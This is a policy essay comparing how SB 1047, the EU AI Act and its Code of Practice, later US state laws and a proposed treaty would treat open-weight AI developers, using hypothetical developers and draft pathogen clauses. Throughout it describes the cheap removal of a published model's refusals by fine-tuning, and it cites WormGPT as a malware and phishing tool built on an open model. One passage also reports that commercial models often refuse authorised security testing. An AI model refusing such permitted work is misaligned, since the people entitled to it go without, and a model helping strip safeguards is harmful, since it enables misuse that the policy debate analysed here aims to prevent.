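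## What existing laws require of open-weight developers

Legislators have already written rules that can be used to check open-weight developers' fear of legal risk. California's SB 1047 came close to a ban on releasing dangerous models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act is in force and covers any developer, including foreign ones, that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Although neither forbids a capability as such, the AI Act requires developers to consider what others might do with their weights before publishing them, and SB 1047 would have required the same.

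### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, test the model before release and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have had to publish the protocol and the audit reports, with sensitive passages removed.

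The most important clause for open weights barred a developer from making a model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Unlike the invented pathogen clause, which depends on how much help a model gives, this one depended on how likely that help was to lead to a critical harm. Developer A's filters and account checks would have counted in its favour, but Developer B's refusals would have counted for less because other people can remove them.

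Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly defends the bill against its critics, concedes this point. It reports that a committed person could remove the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. But ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care, and a court could reach the same verdict without SB 1047. If so, B still faces legal risk after the veto, with the same duty and less guidance on how to meet it.

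Under the bill, however, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with equally powerful models. Most of those companies are closed labs, which can monitor accounts and withdraw a model. Brooks's worry that closed labs would shape the standard of care therefore has a basis in the text, although the comparison was only one factor and not conclusive.

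Two exclusions would have helped B. First, a harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that, because of the words "ordinary person", the bill still covered a model that pieces together obscure virology papers as an expert would. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill. Second, by his account, B would not have been liable for a criminal's modified copy if the criminal could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without B's.

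The penalties were smaller than the debate suggested. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $150 million of computing to train, the maximums would be $15 million and $45 million. A court could also award damages, which were not capped in this way. Brookings reports that Anthropic had asked the state to limit these penalties to cases of actual or imminent harm, so a closed lab's lobbying also reduced the risk for open-weight developers.

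### Shutdown and modified copies

The duty to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" caused the most alarm, and the legislature changed its wording twice. Wiener, the bill's author, had said early on that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, and he promised to make that clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. An amendment of 20 June 2024 limited the duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", but the same definition also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Read literally, the definition would still have required B to be able to switch off its original model wherever it was running. The August amendments applied the "controlled by a developer" limit to original models too.

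Cloud companies also had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This might have stopped a large operation that rented its machines, but not someone running a downloaded copy at home.

The rules on modified copies changed too. Brookings notes that under the 16 May version, a company could alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking on any of the liability. Under the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became its developer and took on all of a developer's duties. Calvin points out that no agency could have changed the $10 million figure, so people who adapted models on a small budget would have been permanently exempt from those duties.

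This division makes sense when a company spends $20 million turning B's model into a new product. But developer C, who removes the model's refusals for $2.50, one four-millionth of the threshold, would have had no duties under the bill, while B would have had to explain in its protocol how its tests allowed for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Wiener had also promised that developers would not be responsible for models that others had "significantly" fine-tuned, but a modification as cheap as C's would hardly have qualified.

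It is less clear whether B would have been liable for C's copy. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes C's copy. The exclusion was probably a drafting mistake, since the legislature wanted developers to test for this kind of change. A prosecutor could also have argued that B's own model had materially enabled the harm.

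### The critics' objections and the final text

In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a mandate to meet standards that did not exist. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing. Both had a point. There was no official safety test for B to fail, and it would have written its own, taking account of government guidance and industry practice. But it could not have known beforehand whether a court would accept that test, and it could not have gone back and done better once the weights were public.

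Li (2024) objected to the shutdown duty in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, published on 6 August. Her reading was defensible then, because the bill still contained the loose wording about "a covered model", but it was no longer defensible by the end of the month. She also warned that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models. The bill required reasonable care rather than prediction of every use, and only from developers who spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning.

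Her argument about universities is stronger. Defenders of the bill replied that academics did not train models large enough to be covered, as she had acknowledged. But her students study models that companies publish, and an exemption for universities would not replace those models if the companies stopped publishing them.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in TIME after the August amendments that legislators should regulate applications rather than the technology. He argued that an electric motor can drive a blender or a guided bomb, and that its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. The final text did not require such a guarantee. Ng's approach, like that of the French, German and Italian paper of 2023, is also weak when misuse happens in secret.

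Ng's better argument was that companies would need lawyers to interpret the requirements, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales to pay for them. He thought this would discourage open releases, though he conceded that the cost thresholds had made the bill "less bad". An audit costs little compared with a $100 million training run, but the developer also had to file a statement of compliance every year for as long as its model remained in public use. A closed developer could have retired an old model and stopped filing, while an open developer's model might have stayed in use for a decade without the developer being able to stop it. The bill appears to have made no allowance for that.

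Other open-source organisations criticised the bill without rejecting its purpose. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported responsible development and wanted changes to protect the open-source community. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) credited him with several improvements but still expected the bill to concentrate the industry further. Mozilla complained that nothing required the state to update the computing thresholds as AI proved safe. The final text provided for yearly updates from 2027, subject to approval by a nine-member board with one seat for the open-source community, but it did not oblige anyone to raise the thresholds. The agency could also have lowered them, but not the $100 million cost floor, so it could not have extended the bill to cheaply trained models.

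### Newsom's reason for the veto

Open-source advocates had campaigned for a veto, but Newsom (2024) did not mention open source in his veto message to the state senate on 29 September. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, even though "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He warned that Californians might then feel safer than they were. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

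The two complaints would lead to different laws. A law based on settings and data would be a use prohibition of the sort Ng wanted, while one that covered small but dangerous models would be a capability rule, and a stricter one for open-weight developers, who publish many small models. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Lobbying may have influenced him more than he admits in the message, but he does not endorse the argument that capability rules are unfair to open-weight developers there.

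### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act makes a limited exception for open source. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities and supply information to companies that build on the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, neither duty applies to a model with a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, exempt developers outside Europe also need not appoint a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

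Whether a model qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions depends more on its licence than on whether people can download it. The Commission requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model "without monetisation". BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that a licence for research or non-commercial use only is not enough. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence should qualify, but Muse Spark Open's licence probably would not, because of its commercial conditions.

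A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which in practice means that the model is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.7×10^24 operations for a model with 30 billion parameters, which is below the Act's threshold, and about 3.6×10^25 for one with 400 billion, which is above it.

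The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but the extra duties apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Computing power is therefore only a provisional measure, and the final test is capability or impact. This meets part of Newsom's objection, but an open-weight developer cannot tell from the threshold alone whether the extra duties will apply.

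Above the threshold, the Act imposes the same duties on open and closed developers. They must test their models and protect them against theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. In practice, the effect on open developers depends on what counts as reducing the risk of a model that anyone can alter.

### Publishing weights under the Code of Practice

The fullest answer is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the voluntary code that Meta refused to sign. Suppose that B has signed it and has trained a model above the threshold. B would have to do the following before publishing the weights:

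1. Define levels of risk for each danger, based mainly on what a model can do, and justify which levels are acceptable.
2. Test the model, and compare its risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out everything it can do.
3. Add safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) and fine-tuning attacks, given how B plans to release the model.
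4. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case people disable the safeguards. If it is not, B must not release the model.
5. Give the EU's AI Office a report on all this by the day of release, or shortly afterwards if the office allows a delay.

B does not need the office's permission. It sets and applies its own limits, though it must be able to defend them to the Commission. The Code therefore requires a process in which each developer writes its own prohibition. A company that set its limit at substantial help with a pandemic pathogen would have adopted a prohibition very like the invented clause.

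Publication makes the difference at the third step. A can cite its filters and its control over accounts. B has to show that its safeguards can survive an attack that, by the Brookings figures, once cost less than a restaurant meal. Several of the measures the Code suggests, such as filtering answers or admitting only vetted users, require control of the service. Another is to withhold the weights at first. For a sufficiently dangerous model, B may be able to comply only by operating as a closed lab for a while. The open-weight developers' complaint is accurate on this point, even though the Code's wording is the same for everyone.

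Other provisions are easier on B. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when B publishes them. The duty also does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Signatories must also give independent evaluators access to their models, including versions with few safeguards, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. A has to arrange such access specially and decide whom to trust.

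The Code works least well after a model is released. If someone discovered a flaw in June, as in the earlier example, B would have to reassess the risk, update its report and, if the risk was no longer acceptable, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". B cannot recall private copies, and the Code does not settle whether an honest attempt would be enough. B's best legal protection is therefore the work it does before publication, especially setting a safety margin wide enough to allow for discoveries like the one in June.

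The Act still binds a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, which must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### When a modifier becomes responsible in Europe

The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider, the Act's term for the responsible developer, only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that if only the original developer knows that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

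A modifier above the threshold normally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The rule protects thousands of small businesses that adapt open-weight models, but it also lets C avoid a provider's obligations. If B used 3×10^25 operations, C would need more than 10^25 to count as a provider, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. BCLP describes the rule's aim as catching modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. C's change could greatly increase the systemic risk with hardly any computing power. WilmerHale calls the one-third test "indicative", so the Commission might pursue C anyway, but the Commission's guidance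 is that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases.

California's legislators and the Commission separately arrived at much the same arrangement. Both exempted cheap modifications from regulation and expected the original developer to plan for them. Open-weight developers have good reason to welcome the exemption, because the adaptations that make their models useful are mostly cheap. But it also leaves them as the only party with duties when a cheap modification is dangerous.

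### State laws since the veto

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They can break the law by hiding a danger or ignoring their own framework, but the law does not generally ban releasing a dangerous model. Open-weight developers can meet all of these requirements as easily as closed ones.

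New York made a similar change within a single law, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the central clause of SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the ban and closely follows SB 53.

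| Law | Status | Forbids a capability? | Restricts release? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Process, audits and disclosure |
| AI Act with the Code | In force | No | Yes for signatories, if they find the risk unacceptable | Process and reports to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | In force | No | No general ban | Disclosure |
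| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Replaced | No | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Process and disclosure |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in 2027 | No | No general ban | Disclosure |

Massachusetts was considering a stricter bill in 2026. Axios reported in July that Anthropic had endorsed a version that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, require public reports of the findings and allow the attorney general to sue. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Published weights are easy to test repeatedly, but a developer that has released them would find it harder to act on a bad result in the second year.

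### Predictions and documented cases

There appears to be no documented case of an authority stopping or delaying an open-weight release, or fining a developer for one, under any of these laws. SB 1047 never took effect, and the RAISE Act has not yet done so. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too little to show how the Commission will treat an open-weight developer that gets a difficult decision wrong.

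Most of the evidence of harm consists of predictions. In 2024, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the ultimate fear about the bill, SB 1047, was that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce liability. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported the same worry and noted that many startups could not afford to train their own models. Meta did withhold the weights of its best model in April 2026, but SB 1047 had failed a year and a half earlier, so a developer can evidently close a model without such a law.

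During the Californian debate, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned in a letter to Wiener that companies might not release models in California. The letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published in August 2024, called this "not entirely speculative" because Meta had just decided to keep its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of Europe. Meta did withhold them, but the AI Act's duties for such models were still a year away, and Meta's quarrel with European regulators at the time was largely about using people's data for training. The case shows that legal uncertainty can keep a model out of a market, but it is little evidence about the effect of capability rules, since privacy law applies to closed models too.

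Developers have continued to release open-weight models under the laws now in force. Meta published Muse Glimmer eight days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and the much larger Muse Spark Open in October. These releases show that the present rules do not make open-weight publication impossible, though the rules may still discourage some of it. A company that drops a release on its lawyers' advice has no reason to announce it, and no regulator records the decision. The best-documented case in 2026 of a government forcing a frontier developer to withdraw its models remains the June export-control order against Anthropic, whose models were closed.

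## How to draft a prohibition that is neutral between open and closed release

The EU's Code of Practice uses the same wording for every developer, but a company that wants to publish the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model may have to keep them closed for a while to comply. Whether such a rule is neutral depends on what "neutral" means. A prohibition is formally neutral, or release-neutral, if it applies the same test to open-weight and closed models. It is neutral in effect if compliance places a similar burden on both kinds of developer, counting delays and abandoned releases as well as money.

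Anthropic's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is formally neutral. According to *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a comment by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the proposal is defensible in principle, but a well-funded frontier lab can bear the burden of testing more easily than a small open-source team.

That comparison mixes differences in size with differences in release method. A small closed startup would struggle to pay for a $3 million test just as a small open-weight developer would. Exempting weaker models, which Anthropic supports, helps both. Comparing developers A and B, which have the same model, better isolates the effect of release method if they also have the same amount of money. Any remaining difference comes from A keeping its weights and B publishing them.

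### Why "open" and "closed" are poor legal categories

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that a legislator who tried to deal with that difference by defining an "open model" and giving it separate rules would find that the definition failed, because openness is not a single property. They divide an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. A developer can be open about some of these and secretive about others. If developer A published its training code and safety records while developer B published only its weights, most people would call B's model the open one, but an auditor might learn more about how A's model was made.

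Nobel and colleagues also think the two labels make a complete ban seem more natural than it should. In earlier disputes over open-source software, governments tried to restrict particular kinds of program, such as strong encryption, and an American court barred the publication of a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs, but governments never came close to outlawing open-source software as such. Some proposals for AI would have ruled out the open release of certain frontier models altogether. Their example is SB 1047, which they believe imposed duties after release that no open-weight developer could meet. This is truer of the bill's early versions than of its final text. Still, the history is a reason to prefer a prohibition on one narrow capability to a licensing scheme for powerful models in general.

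The same article criticises policymakers for focusing on weights. The criticism is fair if the aim is competition or transparency, since a company can publish its weights and still dominate the supply of chips or data. It is less persuasive for the pathogen clause, because someone who has only the training code would have to pay to train the model before it could help them.

A neutral prohibition should leave out the words "open" and "closed" and specify access instead: who can obtain the weights, on what conditions, and how much help they can then get from the model. This wording also covers arrangements that fit neither label, such as weights that 200 approved laboratories may download. It is probably easier to defend in court too. Mishcon de Reya points out that regulators generally care about foreseeable risk, capability and the likelihood of harm, so a test based on capability is easier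 to justify than a rule based on openness.

### Four versions of the pathogen clause

The invented clause on pandemic pathogens did not specify which safeguards count when a court judges a model. Here are four versions that do:

1. No developer may train a model that could give an untrained person substantial help in producing a pandemic pathogen, whatever safeguards surround it.
2. No developer may make available a model that gives an untrained person such help, judged with its safeguards as they stand on the day of release.
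3. No developer may make available a model that gives an untrained person such help, counting only the safeguards that would survive foreseeable modification.
4. No developer may make available a model that, after foreseeable modification, gives an untrained person substantially more help than a stated baseline of existing tools and information.

All four are formally neutral, but they give different results for A's hosted service, B's published weights and C's copy without the refusals.

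| Draft | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbids building the capability | Breach | Breach | Breach, if fine-tuning counts as training |
| 2. Counts safeguards on release day | Complies | Complies | Breach |
| 3. Counts only safeguards that survive modification | Complies, if its safeguards and its security against theft are good enough | Breach, unless its refusals can survive | Breach |
| 4. Forbids adding risk beyond a baseline | Complies while its safeguards hold | Breach if it is first to publish the capability | Depends on whether the baseline includes B's model |

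**Draft 1** comes closest to neutrality in effect, because neither A nor B may have the model. It resembles the Beijing scientists' lines on what systems should be able to do. But legitimate users, such as a vaccine laboratory, would lose the capability too, even if A checked their identity and watched every request. The draft is also hard to enforce, since inspectors would have to find out what companies are training before they release anything.

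**Draft 2** is the version B would choose. B complies by training its model to refuse before publishing it, and only C breaks the law. But C's work may cost only a few dollars, so B's compliance gives the public very little protection. If someone discovers in June how to get round the refusals in A's service, A could leave the flaw alone, because the draft applies only to the day of release. A legislator would surely want to add a duty to repair the service. A would then have a continuing duty that B does not have, so a prohibition can also fail to be neutral in effect by burdening the closed developer more.

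Draft 3 applies to everyone and never mentions weights, but in effect it bans open release above the line for as long as refusals remain easy to remove. Anyone can foresee that someone will try to remove a published model's refusals. If no safeguard can withstand this, B's refusals don't count, and B may not publish any model above the line. A may still sell access to the same model, because its customers cannot change its filters.

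Its supporters must at least apply it consistently. Theft is foreseeable too, and would make A's filters and account checks useless. A court that counts the removal of B's refusals should also count the theft of A's weights. Likewise, if A lets customers fine-tune its model through its service, the court should ask whether they could remove the model's refusals that way.

Suppose A has a 3% chance each year of losing its weights to thieves who publish them. Over five years the chance is about 14%. That may be too high for a model that could help start a pandemic, in which case A would have to improve its security or give up the model. This makes draft 3 fairer, but the two developers are still not in the same position. A can spend money to reduce its five-year risk from 14% to 1%. B's risk is 100% as soon as it publishes the weights, so B can comply only by changing what the model knows or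 inventing a way to make its refusals last.

**Draft 4** could help B in a different way. If an equally capable model is already available for download, B's release adds little and may be lawful. A developer slightly behind the leaders can then publish without showing that its model is harmless in itself. More strangely, if B's weights and a method for removing their refusals are already public, C has saved people only a little work, and a court might decide that this is not substantial.

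A baseline that moves with each release also lets developers weaken the prohibition in small steps. If ten developers in turn each increased the help available to an untrained person by 5%, each might pass the test, but together they would have increased it by 63%. Fixing the baseline at the date of the treaty prevents this, but a developer could then break the law by publishing a copy of something that everyone already has. The drafters must also decide whether an unlawful release counts towards the baseline. Counting it means that one violation makes the next developer's release legal, while excluding it means that the law goes on forbidding a release that no longer makes much difference.

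If a model has the dangerous capability and its refusals can be removed, no wording of the law can allow A to sell it, allow B to publish it and also keep its help away from untrained people. Draft 1 stops both companies. Draft 2 allows both and gives up most of the protection. Draft 3 keeps the protection and A's sales but stops B. Draft 4 lets B publish only after somebody else's release has weakened the protection.

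### Who is responsible after release

Many complaints about capability rules are actually about duties that open-weight developers cannot perform once their models are public. The simplest remedy is to limit a developer's duties to what it controls, as the final text of SB 1047 and the Paris Call did for shutdowns. A developer that offers its model as a service would still have to repair or withdraw that service.

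The drawback of this limit is that nobody may have a duty to deal with a dangerous copy. The limit could also encourage a developer to give up control. If A no longer wanted to maintain an ageing model, it could publish the weights and most of its duties would end. The law's most careful check therefore needs to come before publication, because the developer will have far fewer duties afterwards.

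A second remedy transfers responsibility to people who modify the model substantially. Nobel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J for writing malware and convincing phishing emails. Under this remedy, the makers of WormGPT would be responsible for it, not the developers of GPT-J. This removes much of the legal uncertainty for B, but it does little for a victim if the modifier is anonymous or has no money.

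A rule that makes anyone who "substantially" modifies a model responsible for it needs to define "substantially". Existing rules mostly measure a modification by its computing power or cost, so someone who weakens a safeguard at little expense can escape responsibility. It would be better to measure the modification's effect. For example, anyone who knowingly weakens a safeguard and passes the model on could become responsible for the result, whatever the work cost.

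"Knowingly" matters because people can weaken a model's safety training by accident. The Centre for Future Generations reports research in which ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning had this effect, often without standard tests detecting it. Without a requirement of knowledge, a clinic that adapted B's model to write appointment letters might be liable if someone else used the adapted model to make a pathogen. The requirement will also let some careless modifiers escape liability. Legislators could reduce that problem by asking anyone who publishes a modified version of a highly capable model to repeat a basic safety test, although this would be a nuisance for the thousands of people who share harmless adaptations.

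Holding C responsible does not settle whether B was right to publish. A law could punish C for removing the refusals and still require B to have tested how easily someone could remove them.

### Testing with a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a developer who takes certain steps will not be punished if something goes wrong anyway. For example, an open-weight developer could give its weights to independent testers before publication. The testers would try to remove the model's refusals and see how much it then helped with prohibited tasks. If the model passed, the developer could publish the weights without fearing that a later discovery would make the release unlawful.

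A safe harbour would be very valuable to B. Mishcon de Reya observes that there is no precedent for deciding whether a company is negligent if it releases a frontier open-weight model that later enables a large attack, so a developer's lawyers can hardly estimate the cost of that risk. With a safe harbour, the developer would instead have to pay for a test and accept some delay.

The certainty would leave the public to suffer the harm from whatever the testers missed. The law can make A's protection conditional on continued repairs to the service, but B's can depend on little besides honesty. B should lose its protection if it hid bad results, but would keep it if it tested properly and was unlucky. To compensate, legislators could require a wider margin of safety before publication. B would then be unable to publish some models that A may sell, even though both took the same test.

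Neutrality also depends on who does the testing. The Centre for Future Generations wants government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods. It recommends the "safety case" approach of Britain's AI Security Institute, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. Mishcon de Reya similarly thinks that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. If a public institute also paid for the tests, poorer developers would be at less of a disadvantage. The institute would need enough money and staff to test models promptly, since a six-month wait could make a model obsolete before its release.

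### Stages and tiers between closed and open

Staged release gives a developer more chances than a single test on a single day to find a mistake while it can still correct it. B might offer its model only through a service for three months, then let approved researchers download the weights, and finally publish them for everyone.

The Centre for Future Generations proposed a system of this kind in July 2025, in which the degree of openness would depend on demonstrated safety. Anyone could still download most models. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked. The Centre's examples come from medicine, where repositories such as the UK Biobank share sensitive data with approved users who must protect it. Other people could use the model in a "sandbox", an isolated environment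 for running experiments without receiving the weights.

One argument for common tiers is that companies now apply different standards when deciding whether to release a model's weights. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and did not release the weights. DeepSeek published R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The Centre concedes that those benchmarks did not measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so the comparison does not show that R1 was equally dangerous. Even so, one company's caution achieves less if another can publish a similar model after minimal testing.

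Tiers would also burden B, which would need to run a service, check applications and pay for security. All of these are easier for a company that already sells access to its models. The delay may be a serious disadvantage too. Nobel and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 that open models lagged closed ones by about three months on average. A compulsory six-month trial would extend that lag to about nine months.

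The risk of a leak also grows with the number of approved downloads. If 500 laboratories each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%, and a single leak is enough to make the model public. The risk accumulates in the same way for a data repository, but a stolen medical record does not help anyone build anything. For a model with dangerous virology capabilities, the list of approved laboratories would have to be short, which would exclude most of the people who benefit from open weights.

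A sandbox avoids this danger but does not suit users who need weights on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers use open-weight models for confidential material that must not leave their own systems, and for work that needs a reliable record for a court or regulator. They also note that commercial models often refuse authorised security work, such as testing a client's defences. The firm would prefer tiered access with real accountability over having to choose between unrestricted downloads and a service that the supplier can downgrade without notice.

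Another compromise is to publish some components and withhold others. A developer could release its training code, test results and a description of its data while withholding the weights. Auditors would learn a lot, but customers could not run the model independently. The developer could instead publish the weights and withhold the training data. The Centre warns that releasing both makes retraining and misuse easier, though withholding the data does not remove what the model has already learned. For the pathogen clause, publishing the other components is mostly useful as a limited substitute when the weights are too dangerous to release.

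The Centre admits that some future models may be too capable for any safe open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It thinks this may be the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree. Its proposal therefore narrows the ban in draft 3 and adds exceptions, but keeps the ban for the most capable models.

### Thresholds that expire or change

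A threshold that seems sensible today may be pointless in three years, either because equally capable models are widely available or because a weaker model has turned out to be dangerous. A treaty could therefore make the prohibition expire unless the parties renew it. This would protect open-weight developers from an obsolete rule that no government bothers to repeal. But one reluctant government might let a necessary rule lapse, or demand something in exchange for renewing it.

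The alternative is a technical body that revises the thresholds, as one of the Global Call's organisers suggested. The Centre for Future Generations points to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly examines developments in chemistry that could affect the chemical weapons treaty. A similar board could decide when a new training method, or a new defence against pathogens, required different thresholds.

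Loosening a threshold is easy for everyone, because B can then publish the model it held back. Tightening one doesn't undo B's earlier releases, so cautious legislators have a reason to start with a strict threshold and relax it as evidence comes in. That caution would burden B most. With a firm review date, B would at least know how long it might have to wait, and requiring the board to publish its reasons would make it harder to keep a threshold merely because it suited the incumbents.

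### A treaty that would stop both

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that makes little attempt to preserve frontier development, open or closed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades.

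Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

- Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal.
- Further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10^23 operations.
- Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The limits are very low by current standards. The highest is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, took about three times as much computing as the draft would allow. Training a model the size of Muse Glimmer on 15 trillion tokens would also take about three times the limit. The technical body that runs the agreement could make exceptions for safe and specialised uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

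Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Draft 1 of the pathogen clause has the same problem, because a developer might discover only after training that it had broken the law. Computing power is a crude substitute for capability, but a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it.

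The treaty is strict, but it does not single out open release. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which covers all fifteen articles, mentions no rule against publishing weights. The article on research would bar governments from allowing anyone to publish, teach or fund "Banned Research", which could include much better methods of training general-purpose models. A developer could apparently publish the weights of a permitted model but not a forbidden method for making a stronger one. A closed lab could not use such a method in secret either, because the research itself would be illegal.

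Scher and colleagues also accept that governments cannot recall what developers have already released. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations, many of them with open weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using those weights, so their draft would only prevent large amounts of further training. C could therefore carry on, because removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the lowest of the three limits, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach. The agreement can prevent a dangerous new model from existing, but it offers little protection if a model that can help with pathogens is already public. The researchers give this as a reason to stop early, before governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

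The effects would not be entirely equal either, because companies could keep running their existing models, including current versions of ChatGPT. The leading closed labs would keep selling the strongest models in the world, and Mistral could not train a competitor. Mensch fears this freeze, though the closed labs would also lose the chance to improve their products, and therefore much of their value to investors.

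Users of open weights would lose some privacy and independence. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to put it in a facility that the coalition monitors. One copy of Muse Spark Open could fit on 11 H100s at one byte for each of its 816 billion parameters, so a small organisation could still run it privately. A bank that wanted to serve all its staff would probably need more than 16 and have to accept inspectors. Scher and colleagues reply that people with smaller clusters could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers do now. That is true, but some businesses choose open weights because they do not want to depend on someone else's data centre.

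In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also tighten the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. The agreement would come up for review every three years. A sudden tightening would be easier for B to accept than a retroactive limit on released models, since it might stop a training run but would not make an old download illegal.

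Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Their draft still shows that a prohibition can treat open and closed developers equally if legislators are prepared to stop everyone. Most open-weight developers would not regard this as a victory, because they want to publish better models, and a rule that also stops OpenAI would still prevent that.

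### How much of the objection drafting can answer

Careful drafting can address the complaint about legal uncertainty. The pathogen clause could require a test before release, in which experts try to remove the model's refusals, and protect any developer that passes honestly. After publication, the developer would be responsible only for the copies it controls, and anyone who knowingly removed a safeguard and shared the result would be responsible for doing so. B would know the rule before it published, and no third party could later make a lawful release unlawful. Public funding for the test would answer most of the complaint about small teams.

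These provisions would not help B, which publishes its weights, if its model failed. A, which keeps its weights private, could add filters, improve its security and sell access to an equally dangerous model, while B would have to remove the dangerous knowledge or withhold the weights. Legislators can avoid this result by stopping A as well, or by letting B publish and accepting that untrained people will get dangerous help from the model. They cannot avoid it with better wording unless someone develops safeguards that users cannot remove from published weights.

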